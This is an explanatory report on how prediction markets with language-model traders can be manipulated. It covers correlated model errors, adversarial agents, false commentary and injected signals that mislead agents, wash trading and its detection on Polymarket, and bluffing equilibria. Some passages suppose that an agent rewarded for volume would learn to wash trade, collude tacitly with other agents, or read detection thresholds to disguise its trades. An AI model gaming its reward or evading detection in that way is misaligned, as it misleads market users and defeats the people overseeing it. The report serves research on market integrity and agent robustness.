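| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation rose sharply in all three. Begin and colleagues argue that this happened because preference training concentrates a model's probability on the kind of answer raters liked, so separate samples come out the same. The Princeton comparison is the weakest, because a model that scores 54% on a two-way choice is mostly guessing, and guesses are naturally uncorrelated.

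Accuracy also rose after preference training, by ten points in the larger Tulu model. Ten copies of that model count as 1.9 independent traders before preference training and 1.3 after it. The table compares single agents, so it doesn't show which version would set better prices. After preference training, a manipulator would find fewer questions on which the agents are wrong, but the agents would disagree less when they are wrong.

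Mixing model families helped more than any other change that Begin and colleagues tried. Across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models of similar size, ρ averaged 0.68 for two agents from the same family and 0.40 for two from different families. If every pair came from different families, ten agents would count as 2.2 independent ones. With five agents from each of two families, 20 of the 45 pairs come from the same family, and N_eff is closer to 1.7. Giving copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear change in accuracy.

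### Agents told to bet against the truth

In another test, Begin and colleagues told some agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. The market was right 67.6% of the time with one such adversary among ten agents, 59.2% with five and 59.6% with nine.

The adversaries were weak, which makes staying above 50% with nine of them less impressive. If they had always bet against the answer an honest agent would give, the correlation between their errors and honest agents' errors would have been about −0.70. It was −0.33, which suggests that the small model often failed to follow the instruction.

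In a second version, an adversary skipped its bet whenever the price of the right answer was above 0.65. With eight adversaries, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%, and with nine it rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. The adversaries skipped about 45% of their trades. Begin and colleagues call this skipping self-deterrence, since overturning a strong consensus is expensive under the LMSR.

This result overstates the protection. The experiment's software used the answer key to block trades, so the agents never decided for themselves that a trade was too expensive. Blocking trades may have directly helped the market. An adversary that was mistaken about the truth would bet on the right answer by accident, and once the price had passed 0.65, the rule kept the other adversaries from pushing it back. This could explain why a market with eight adversaries scored higher than one with none.

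The agents were also overconfident, usually stating a confidence of 0.9 to 1.0. Honest agents therefore bet heavily and soon produced the consensus that triggered the rule. Begin and colleagues accept that this makes the result an upper bound. A manipulator with a large stake outside the market would also have less reason to give up at 0.65.

### From quiz questions to forecasts

The models in these experiments had at most 70 billion parameters and are much weaker than those available to operators in late 2026. The fixed betting rule kept agents from reasoning about why the price had moved. TruthfulQA may also inflate ρ, because its questions target misconceptions that models learn from the same human writing. Its questions have known answers, unlike those in most prediction markets, which are about future events.

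Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested forecasts instead, asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that Metaculus had already settled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, although three different companies built them. By the formula above, the three models together count as 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro's own figure is 1.3).

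However, this measure treats bad luck as error. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give each of many events a 60% chance. Each is off by −0.4 when an event happens and by +0.6 when it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither has made a mistake. A manipulator can't exploit this correlation, but could exploit models that depart from the best available estimate in the same way. The correlation between those departures is probably lower than 0.77.

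### Misleading by trades and by words

A manipulator can mislead other traders through the price or through what they read. Trading to distort the price loses money if other traders correct it. Publishing a false article may cost almost nothing, and the same article can reach every agent that searches for the topic. If the article changes the agents' estimates, they will help move the price instead of correcting it.

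In a first comparison of markets with debate, Begin and colleagues had the same kinds of agents exchange arguments about each question instead of trading. With one adversary among ten agents, debate beat the market by 74.0% to 67.6%. With nine adversaries, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%.

Ross, So and colleagues studied false commentary more directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). They simulated the market for a single asset, more like a company's shares than a contract that pays $1. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the session and fell to 90 after two thirds. Language-model agents received a noisy signal of the true value and traded alongside noise traders. Ross and colleagues varied the agents' share of the market from zero to 100% and measured the average gap between the price and the true value.

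Under ordinary conditions, the gap shrank steadily as the agents' share grew, whichever of the three models they used. The model that placed the largest orders for a given mispricing did best. The agents' similarity helped here because they all pushed the price towards the same correct value.

Ross and colleagues then showed every agent eight comments in every round. In one version, the comments were generic and mixed. In the other, all eight said that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30%. The table shows the results for markets made up entirely of language models. The last two columns give the share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value.

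| Model | Average price gap, no commentary | Correct direction, generic commentary | Correct direction, false commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash* | 1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 100% | 42% |

*The Lite version in the test without commentary.

With false commentary, the price gap grew as the agents' share of the market rose. When agents made up the whole market, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. If the value jumped to 120 while the price was still near 100, the right response was to buy, but an agent that believed the commentary would put the value below 100 and sell. Sonnet, the strongest of the three models on general benchmarks, was misled the most, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

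The test was harsh on the agents. Every agent read the same claim in every round, nobody contradicted it, and the comments even told agents to trade on the lower value. The market had no informed people who could profit from the mistake. The experiment therefore shows how the failure works, but not how often a false story would succeed in a real market.

Mixing model families may not solve this problem. Ross and colleagues divide the behaviour that mispricing doesn't explain into three parts, which are shared by one model family, shared by all agents in the market, or specific to each agent. Mixing families helps to cancel only the first part, but a false story that every agent reads adds to the second.

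A manipulator can move the price without trading, by spreading a false story that the agents believe, even if agents don't dominate the market. Suppose agents hold 30% of the money, and the story convinces them all that an event with a 50% chance has a 75% chance. Smart and colleagues' formula for a whale then gives a price rise of 7.5 cents, or 11.5 cents if the other traders give the market price half the weight in forming their own beliefs.

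Even true information can mislead an agent if someone changes how it is presented. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated firms that let language models set their prices. Reformatting a rival's prices, reordering the entries or adding a vague sentence about market conditions changed the agents' decisions, although none of these edits told them what to do. The added sentences had the largest effect, and bigger models were not consistently more resistant. These agents priced products, so the size of the effects may not carry over to prediction markets, but trading agents also rely on data feeds and summaries prepared by others.

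Misleading comments don't always make a market less accurate. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran LMSR markets in which each of three language-model traders held part of the evidence. Letting them post public comments made no detectable difference to average accuracy, even though the comments often withheld or misstated what the trader knew. Those agents had private evidence and could tell that the comments came from rival traders, whereas the false claims in Ross and colleagues' test were presented as market commentary.

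### Stronger models, varied models and people

Better models make fewer mistakes for a manipulator to exploit, but their remaining mistakes tend to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks would match 33% of the time, though some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if the models came from different companies.

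Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in trading decisions. Across seven models, the correlation between models in behaviour unrelated to mispricing rose with their general ability, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs in that analysis all come from these seven models, so the statistical evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

Galanis tested markets with stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models in April 2026). They did better than the original models on the three easier of his four puzzles. In the hardest, traders had to work out what others knew from the fact that the price had not moved. Prices in that puzzle ended close to the truth in 18.7% of the original markets and 16.7% of those with the newer models. The newer models mostly replaced confident errors with prices near 0.50, which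 is an improvement for anyone reading the price. Today's models are stronger still and may do better.

Most of Galanis's teams were three copies of one model, yet the typical market reached the right answer in the two easiest puzzles. Each copy had a different piece of evidence, so sharing a model did not make them redundant. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly describes work in which giving agents separate evidence prevented herding. Agents on a real platform could get this benefit if their operators had different sources, but not if they all ran the same web search.

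Using different models can also help if their forecasts differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best set of five forecasts used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 from that set lowered its score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were the least like the others'. The sample is small and the gains are modest, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. A market with agents from several companies may still have few independent forecasts.

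People are the other possible source of independence. Abels and Lenaerts found in 2025 that groups combining people and language models beat groups of only people or only models, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The people were individually less accurate than the models but more varied.

How much people help depends on how much weight they get. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Suppose ten people have a correlation of 0.2 with each other and with ten equally accurate agents, and the agents have a correlation of 0.70 with each other. The people alone count as 3.6 independent traders, the agents alone as 1.4, and all twenty, equally weighted, as 2.8. The combined average is therefore more accurate than the agents' average but less accurate than the people's. In a market the weights depend on money,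 so a few well-funded operators using one model could outweigh a large and varied crowd.

People and models may also share more errors than that example assumes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.22 on the results of social science experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. Asking the model to reason differently usually left the correlation positive.

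The 0.96 figure is doubtful because the human forecasts in that data had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% to every yes/no question. A mistake in recording the outcomes could produce both the poor scores and the near-perfect correlation. The lower figure, 0.22, is more plausible and would mean that people forecast with a good deal of independence.

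That independence could shrink if people consult the same models before they bet. Spiro tested this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After accounting for the tendency of forecasts to move towards the truth, he found no significant shift towards the models' forecasts. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Nobody has run the same test on the people who trade on Polymarket or Kalshi.

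## Wash trading and false volume

Wash trading is buying and selling with no real change of position, in order to make a market look busier than it is. Many people take heavy trading as a sign that the price reflects the views of a large crowd, so false volume can mislead them even if the trader doesn't move the price or publish anything untrue.

### What counts as a wash trade

In its *Futures Glossary*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) defines wash trading as making trades that look like purchases and sales "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". The CFTC adds that the glossary's definitions do not state its views on legal meaning. The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 bans wash trading. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study that flagged 14% of Polymarket's wallets, quotes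 the CFTC's definition.

In the simplest case, one person controls two accounts, and the first sells 100 Yes shares to the second at 60 cents. The exchange records 100 shares of volume, but the owner has the same shares and the same cash as before. Two people can do the same by agreeing to pass shares back and forth. *Wash Trades*, a guide from the futures exchange CME Group, defines the practice partly by the traders' intent, a criterion that is hard to apply to a program.

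Market makers also buy and sell quickly and often end up holding nothing, but they trade with strangers and can lose money while they hold shares. Arbitrage is closer to the CFTC's wording, because someone who buys Yes at 48 cents and No at 49 takes no market risk. But the arbitrageur trades with strangers, at prices open to anyone, for the 3-cent profit. Sirolly and colleagues mention two of the largest traders on Intrade, an earlier prediction market, who closed more than half of their positions within the same second in 2012. Both were doing arbitrage, so speed alone can't identify a wash trader.

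Wash traders usually want the price to stay still, but wash trading can also be used to manipulate it, because linked accounts can trade with each other at any price between the best offers to buy and sell. In one thinly traded football market on Polymarket, two linked wallets traded No shares at 94.9 cents and then at 98.4 cents about a minute later, with nobody else trading in between. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) remove suspected wash trades before reading prices as forecasts, since such trades can change the last price without carrying any information.

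A dispute over Kalshi was about the difference between wash trading and market making. In September 2026, people on X accused the exchange of inflating volume in its perpetual futures, which are bets on cryptocurrency prices with no end date and are separate from its event contracts. Kalshi (2026) replied that the trades were between one market maker, which kept losing, and hundreds of faster traders, who kept winning. It argued that you would expect neither side of a wash trade to make a profit or a loss.

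That test isn't enough on its own. Sirolly and colleagues found a Polymarket wallet named Mazric that bought 33,970 shares on one side of a baseball game while a linked wallet, Therzia, bought the other side. Both held their shares until the market settled, so one made a large profit and the other an equal loss. Kalshi's better evidence is the number of separate traders. The exchange can check that number in its own records, but outsiders can't.

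### Reasons to fake volume

The most likely motive for wash trading on Polymarket is the hope of receiving a free token. Cryptocurrency companies often reward past users with a new token, and they tend to give more to the most active. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it would do this, after long speculation. Sirolly says in *Polymarket volume inflated by 'artificial' activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) that genuine trading peaks with news about the events, while wash trading is more likely to peak after rumours about the token. This timing suggests that the token motivates wash trading, but it doesn't establish any particular trader's motive.

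Exchanges can create a similar motive by paying traders directly for volume. Kalshi began doing this in September 2025 for trades priced between 3 and 97 cents. It also pays market makers in perpetual futures, but for keeping offers open whether or not anyone accepts them, so those payments give no reason to wash trade.

Volume also attracts attention. By default, Polymarket's home page ranks markets by trading volume over the past 24 hours, so a few accounts can push a contract up the list.

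False volume may also make a price more persuasive to people or to learned agents, though this is only a guess. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold, manipulated prices recovered better in markets with recent trading. A wash trader can produce recent trading without adding anyone who would correct the price. If that led other traders to trust the price more, it would be easier to manipulate.

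Polymarket's volume is especially easy to inflate because the platform counts every share as a dollar, even one bought for a tenth of a cent. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Inca Digital found about $1.75 billion of actual transactions in the 2024 presidential market, where Polymarket showed $2.7 billion. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, 326.5 million shares traded for only $2.6 million. That was the fifth-highest share total in Sirolly and colleagues' data, and they classed 98.5% of the market's volume as likely wash trading.

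The practice continued into 2026. According to Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026), a summary of a Wired report, researchers found $284 million of questionable trades on an Ethiopian election. Polymarket said it flagged the activity immediately and blocked the accounts, but did not explain why the trades had gone on for months. Contracts on a candidate who has already lost suit wash traders because the shares cost almost nothing and news is unlikely to move the price.

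### What false volume costs

False volume is free in an LMSR market without fees, because reversing a trade returns exactly what it cost. The total cost of a series of trades depends only on the share counts at the start and finish, a property called path independence. In the earlier example with b = 100, a program that bought 84.7 Yes shares and immediately sold them back, and did this a hundred times, would add about 16,900 shares and $10,200 to the market's volume, using the same $51.1 each time.

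The trader takes some risk between the purchase and the sale. If someone else pushed the price from 0.70 back to 0.50 before the sale, the shares would sell for only $33.60, a loss of about $17. Smaller and faster round trips reduce that risk.

Because of path independence, splitting a trade among several accounts also doesn't change its total cost. Suppose the platform lets each account buy at most 20 shares. Five accounts with one owner can buy 16.9 shares each, and their payments add up to the same $51.1, because each account starts from the share counts the previous one left. The owner has moved the price to 0.70 without any account breaking the limit. The order-size limits that Smart and colleagues suggest would therefore only work if the platform could tell that the accounts had the same owner.

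In an order book, a wash trader needs a second account to trade with. If the best offer to buy is at 58 cents and the best offer to sell is at 62, one account can offer to sell 100 shares at 60 and the other can buy them immediately. The trader pays any fees and risks a stranger buying the shares first.

Sirolly and colleagues describe an example from a market on the 2024 election result in Pennsylvania. Two wallets passed 7,291 No shares back and forth at 98.3 cents for half an hour. The 90 trades produced about 656,000 shares of volume from roughly $14,500 of capital. Then another trader appears to have taken one of the orders, leaving both wallets with No shares. Until selling the extra shares, the owner stood to lose about $7,160 if the event happened.

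Such losses were small compared with the volume. These two wallets belonged to a network of 1,028 wallets linked by direct transfers of money. The network traded $407 million and lost $511, or about $1.26 per million dollars traded. Polymarket charged no trading fees then. A 1% fee would have cost the network about $4 million. Another group of 109,142 wallets lost $64,160, or 59 cents per wallet, so a reward in tokens worth more than that per wallet would have made the trading profitable.

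### Finding closed groups of wallets

Earlier detection methods looked for closed loops, which are sets of trades that leave every participant with the position they started with. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) used this approach and found $159 million of wash trading on two exchanges. The approach can miss wash trading when an outside trader fills one of the orders or when the wash trader sells the last shares to the market, because the loop then doesn't close.

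Sirolly and colleagues instead look for wallets that keep closing their positions and trade mostly with other wallets that do the same. Their method has four steps:

1. Each wallet gets an initial score between 0 and 1, the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed when it falls to 0.5% of its peak or less.
2. The score becomes the average of two numbers, the wallet's initial score and the mean score of its trading partners, weighted by how much it traded with each.
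3. The second step repeats until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds on Polymarket.
4. In each market, trades between two wallets count as likely wash trades if both scores reach a threshold.

The update in the second step is

x_i = ½ x_i⁰ + ½ Σ b_ij x_j

where x_i⁰ is wallet i's initial score and b_ij is the share of its volume that it traded with wallet j.

The method uses the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 that best separates suspected wash traders from everyone else. This is the threshold with the lowest spillover, the share of the suspects' trading that involves an outsider. If spillover is above 10% at every threshold, the method flags nothing in that market.

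In a hypothetical network of five wallets, A and B have the same owner and trade 950 shares with each other. Wallet M belongs to an honest market maker, who trades 50 shares with A and sells 475 Yes shares to P and 475 No shares to Q. P and Q hold their shares until the market settles, while A, B and M close their positions.

| Wallet | Initial score | After one round | After two rounds | Final score |
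|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wash trader) | 1 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| B (wash trader) | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| M (market maker) | 1 | 0.525 | 0.763 | 0.688 |
| P (buys and holds) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.263 | 0.344 |
| Q (buys and holds) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.263 | 0.344 |

The market maker starts with the same score as the wash traders, but its score falls because it trades mainly with people who hold their shares. At a threshold of 0.9, only A and B qualify. Of the 1,000 shares traded by A or B, 50 went to an outsider, so the spillover is 5%. The method flags the other 950, which make up 49% of the market's volume.

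*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) screens for wash trading by excluding purchases by wallets that trade mostly with a few partners. A simpler screen would do badly.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* sums the squares of each trading partner's share of a wallet's volume and uses a cut-off of 0.5. Wallet A scores 0.91 and B scores 1, but P and Q also score 1, even though they only bought from a market maker. M, at 0.45, is the only wallet below the cut-off.

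The network method needs an order book. Under an LMSR, every trader's only partner is the formula, so wash traders form no closed group.

### Estimates for Polymarket

Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to all 29 billion shares traded on Polymarket's order book from November 2022 to mid-October 2025. It flagged 24.2% of them. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades, and the rates differed widely by category:

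| Category | Share flagged, whole period | Share flagged, highest week |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90% (October 2024) |
| Elections | 17% | 95% (March 2025) |
| Politics | 12% | 60% (December 2024) |
| Crypto | 3% | 21% (October 2025) |

Bots are most active in short-duration cryptocurrency markets, yet crypto had the lowest rate of flagged trades. Heavy automation and heavy wash trading therefore don't seem to coincide, though the periods covered by the data barely overlap because Bitquery's bot counts begin in September 2025.

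These percentages are based on the number of shares traded, so cheap shares weigh heavily in them. Sirolly and colleagues also searched for four patterns, such as pairs of wallets trading back and forth and chains of wallets passing the same shares along. Trades matching these patterns made up about 14% of all shares traded but only about 7% of the money. Wash trading therefore probably accounts for well below a quarter of the money traded.

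The estimates can't be checked directly, because nobody has a list of which trades were really wash trades, but some indirect evidence is encouraging. The method finds almost nothing before June 2024, even with a threshold of 0.8, which suggests that it doesn't often flag honest traders. It also flagged 99.9% of the trading inside the network of 1,028 wallets. But the researchers found that network by following up suspicious wallets, so this result is weak evidence of how much wash trading the method misses elsewhere.

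The method certainly misses some wash trading. It flagged nothing in the three largest markets, all about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, because no threshold kept the spillover under 10%. The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in the presidential market. Neither figure is reliable enough to establish how much wash trading took place.

Other estimates vary with the method. Victor and Weintraud's approach, applied to the same Polymarket data, flagged only 26.5% of the volume that the network method flagged. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) counted only wallets trading with themselves and pairs that swapped roles within about four minutes. In 600 markets in March 2026, the median share was 0.97% and the highest was 22.2%. Dubach calls this a lower bound because it leaves out any scheme that spreads trades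 over more than two wallets. Fan and colleagues applied the network method to the markets in their study, which were mostly about geopolitical conflicts, and flagged 13.8% of shares in data running to September 2026.

### Copies of one model

The Polymarket records show which wallets traded, but not whether a learned agent controlled them. The claims below about learned agents are therefore inferred from the definition and the method, except where they describe the behaviour of actual wallets.

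Whether a trade between two agents is a wash trade depends on who owns the accounts, even if both agents run on the same language model. Suppose one agent offers 100 Yes shares at 60 cents and the other buys them. If the agents belong to two operators who don't know each other, this is not a wash trade, because each operator's position has changed and one will lose what the other gains. If a single operator ran both agents, the same trade would leave that operator's overall position unchanged and could be a wash trade.

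People who see a lawful trade between two copies of the same model may think that two traders studied the question and disagreed, when the agents differed only in their instructions or in the randomness of their answers. Begin and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.70 among copies of Llama. At that level, two agents count as about 1.2 independent traders, so a market could have a lot of lawful trading between copies but reflect very little independent opinion.

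The network method could wrongly flag these agents as wash traders because it uses no information about who owns each wallet. The risk is small in a market with many people, because the agents would be flagged only if they did at least 90% of their trading, by the spillover measure, among themselves. But if every trader in a market were an agent that opened and closed positions in every market it traded, all the initial scores would be 1 and would stay at 1 after averaging, so the method would flag the entire volume. The method works on Polymarket because most ordinary wallets buy and hold. Only 13% of wallets with scores below 0.8 closed positions in at least half of their markets, compared with more than 83% of those scoring 0.9 or above.

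### Agents rewarded for volume

A trained agent could start wash trading without anyone asking it to if its reward depended on volume. Suppose a platform pays traders 0.5% of their volume and charges a 0.2% fee, and an operator trains an agent to maximize its total income. Buying $100 of shares and selling them back at the same price earns $1.00 in rewards and costs $0.40 in fees. The agent gains 60 cents without forecasting anything, so training would reinforce the behavior.

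Under an LMSR, one agent could learn to wash trade alone. In an order book it would need a partner, because Polymarket and Kalshi both block accounts from trading with themselves. If one operator trained several agents together, they could trade with each other. Agents with different operators might also learn to trade back and forth, since each gains when the other fills its orders at a steady price. That would be closer to tacit collusion, and it doesn't fit the CFTC's definition well because the agents never agreed to anything.

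The wash trading that Sirolly and colleagues documented looks automated. One group of 16 wallets passed the same 95 shares along a chain of 985 trades, and another group included more than 43,000 wallets. A short script with fixed rules could do this, so the scale is not evidence of learning.

### Hiding among outside trades

Real wallets already disguise their wash trading. A group of 514 wallets with names like Myrkos and Qorveth mixed in trades with outsiders, left a few shares unsold and sometimes held positions until settlement. The detection method still flagged 94.4% of the trading within the group. Another wallet, monasa, sold 12,000 shares to three partners and bought them back, repeating this 280 times with new partners each time. The method flagged none of these trades because monasa always kept at least 3,000 shares, so it never closed its position while making them.

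In the five-wallet example, if A traded 106 shares with the market maker instead of 50, the spillover would rise to just above 10% and the method would no longer flag any of the 950 false shares. If A lost a cent on each of those 106 shares, avoiding detection would cost about a dollar.

Sirolly and colleagues expect wash traders to adapt if an exchange adopts their method. Someone has to work out a disguise for a fixed-rule program and rewrite its code. A reinforcement learner that lost its rewards whenever the exchange flagged it could find a disguise by trial and error, although rare or delayed penalties would slow it down. A language-model agent could read the method's thresholds in the paper.

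The initial score is easy to replace. Sirolly and colleagues suggest, for example, measuring how much money a wallet ties up, and for how long, per share traded. This should catch monasa, which recycled the same shares for hours. It would also give high initial scores to honest agents that trade quickly, so the method would depend even more on whom those agents trade with.

Sirolly and colleagues recommend judging a platform's activity by open interest, the total value of shares outstanding in unsettled markets. Trading the same shares back and forth doesn't raise it. A trader with two accounts can still inflate it by buying Yes in one and No in the other, but each extra dollar of open interest ties up a dollar until the shares are sold or the market settles. This is true whether the trader is a person, a script or a learned agent. Open interest doesn't measure how many independent opinions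 are behind the money, since a thousand copies of one model can hold real positions.

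## Informed traders who bluff or wait

The argument that markets correct themselves assumes that informed traders will trade on what they know, but they can sometimes earn more by bluffing or waiting. Bluffing is a form of price manipulation in which a trader trades against their own information to mislead others, then profits in the same market by correcting the others' mistakes. Waiting is holding back information to trade on it later. *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* (Chen, Reeves and colleagues, 2007) calls this strategic reticence, and includes trades that move the price only part of the way toward the trader's own estimate.

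### Honest once, but not twice

Under an LMSR, a trader who moves the Yes price from r to r′ gains b log(r′/r) if the event happens and b log((1 − r′)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. The trader can choose r′ but not r, and expects the most profit from setting r′ to their true estimate of the event's probability. Economists call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

That guarantee covers one trade at a time. If the trader plans to trade again, the first trade also influences what others do in between, and therefore the price at which the trader re-enters. Losing money on the first trade can be worthwhile if it leads someone else to leave the price inaccurate.

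### A market on two bits

Suppose Alice and Bob each see one random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and neither sees the other's. The contract pays $1 if both bits are 1, so the price starts at 0.25. The market uses an LMSR with b = 100. Alice trades first, Bob second, and Alice can trade again in a third round before the market settles.

If Alice has a 1, she thinks the event has a 50% chance. If she trades honestly, she raises the price to 0.50. She gains $69.3 if Bob also has a 1 and loses $40.5 if he has a 0, for an average profit of $14.4. Bob can now work out her bit from the price, so he moves it to 1 or 0 and leaves her nothing to gain in the third round.

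Suppose Alice stays out of the first round instead, and Bob infers nothing from her absence. If Bob has a 1, he raises the price to 0.50. Alice then knows that the event will happen and raises the price to 1, earning $69.3. If he has a 0, he cuts the price to 0 and she earns nothing. She earns $34.7 on average by waiting, more than twice as much as by trading honestly.

Waiting also earns Alice more on average if she has a 0, though the gain is smaller. She could cut the price to 0 immediately for a certain $28.8. If she waits, half the time Bob raises the price to 0.50, and she again earns $69.3 by cutting it to 0.

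Trading last is an advantage because, according to *The Structure of Signals* (2012), the trader who goes second in effect sees both traders' information if bets are honest.

Alice could earn far more by bluffing if Bob trusted her. If she had a 0, she could raise the price to 0.50 as if she had a 1, at a cost of $40.5. If Bob had a 1, he would then think the event was certain and raise the price to 1. Alice could then cut it to 0 and, according to the formula, make an infinite profit. No real trader could collect that, but even if Bob stopped at 0.99, the bluff would earn $189.7 on average. Chen, Reeves and colleagues use this argument to prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium here, because Alice could do better by changing her strategy while Bob kept his.

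### When Bob is suspicious

Chen, Reeves and colleagues also work out what happens if Bob knows that Alice might bluff. In the first round, they let her only trade honestly or act as if she had a 1. By their formula, with fair bits, Alice bluffs a third of the time when she has a 0. A price of 0.50 then means there is a 75% chance that she has a 1, so Bob raises the price to 0.75 if he has a 1 too. At that price, Alice earns the same $28.8 with a 0 whether she bluffs or trades honestly.

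The table shows Alice's average profit under each plan. Bob's response is what he does if he has a 1. With a 0, he always moves the price to 0.

| Alice's first move | Bob's response | Profit if she has a 1 | Profit if she has a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades honestly | Trusts her | $14.4 | $28.8 |
| Raises the price to 0.50 | Moves it to 0.99 | $14.9 | $189.7 |
| Raises the price to 0.50 | Moves it to 0.75 | $28.8 | $28.8 |
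| Waits | Moves it to 0.50 | $34.7 | $34.7 |

Bob might also take Alice's silence as a sign that she had a 1 and raise the price to 0.75 instead of 0.50. Waiting with a 1 would then earn her only $14.4, no more than honest trading. But waiting with a 0 would earn her $69.3, so she would wait whenever she had a 0, and Bob's inference would be wrong. When waiting is worth the same to her with either bit, Bob can't infer her bit from her silence.

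*What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) proves a general version of this result. If the traders' information is independent, the first trader's only equilibrium strategy in a three-round market is to leave the price where it started. The proof assumes that each trader's information always adds something to the other's. The two-bit market violates this assumption because a trader with a 0 already knows the outcome, but calculating the profits directly shows that waiting is still an equilibrium. Waiting is more reliable than bluffing because it doesn't require Bob to be naive.

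### When traders reveal what they know

Whether honest trading is an equilibrium depends on how each trader's information relates to the others'. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, consider a market on whether a factory used good or poor materials in a batch of products. One product in a hundred breaks within a month if the materials are good, and one in ten if they are poor. Each buyer knows only whether their own product broke. If you already knew the quality of the materials, learning whether one buyer's product broke would not help you predict whether another's did, so the buyers' signals are independent given the outcome.

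Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove that with such signals, everyone trading honestly at the first opportunity is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if every signal changes its holder's estimate and no two signals lead the same person to the same estimate. If the market has no fixed last round, honest trading at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium that reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades.

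The two bits are independent before the outcome is known, but not after. If the event didn't happen and Alice has a 1, Bob must have a 0. Votes are a more realistic example, since people may vote independently but together determine who wins. For signals of this kind, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium if someone trades more than once and each signal always adds something to the others. In a market with no fixed last round, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

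This second result builds on Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami's paper "Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets" and shows that the problem extends beyond a few contrived cases. "It could happen quite widely that bluffing is profitable," Sami said in The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*.

The two cases differ in whether the traders' signals are substitutes or complements. Signals are complements if they are worth more together than separately. In the two-bit market, Alice's and Bob's bits are each worth $21.6 on average alone, for a total of $43.2, but together they are worth $56.2.

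Now suppose an event has a 50% chance and each trader gets a tip that is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. One tip is worth $19.3 and both together are worth $31.9, less than twice as much, so the tips are substitutes. The first to trade earns $19.3 and the second only $12.6, so both have a reason to trade early.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) generalizes this, using stricter definitions of substitutes and complements. Traders rush to reveal their signals in every equilibrium if the signals are strong substitutes, and delay as long as possible if they are strong complements.

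Gao and colleagues extend the waiting result to markets with many traders and a fixed order of trading. If signals are independent, a trader reveals nothing until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has finished. All the information still reaches the price by the end, because nobody gains by hiding it on their last turn. The delay harms people who consult the price before then, and in a market on an election or a policy, they are the people the forecast is meant for.

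Many real cases fit neither description, because the traders' signals are related both before and after the outcome is known. For the three-round version, in which Alice has two possible signals, Gao and colleagues show that in any equilibrium Alice trades honestly, waits, or mixes honest trades with misleading ones. They give an example in which honest trading is an equilibrium, but they don't prove that an equilibrium always exists.

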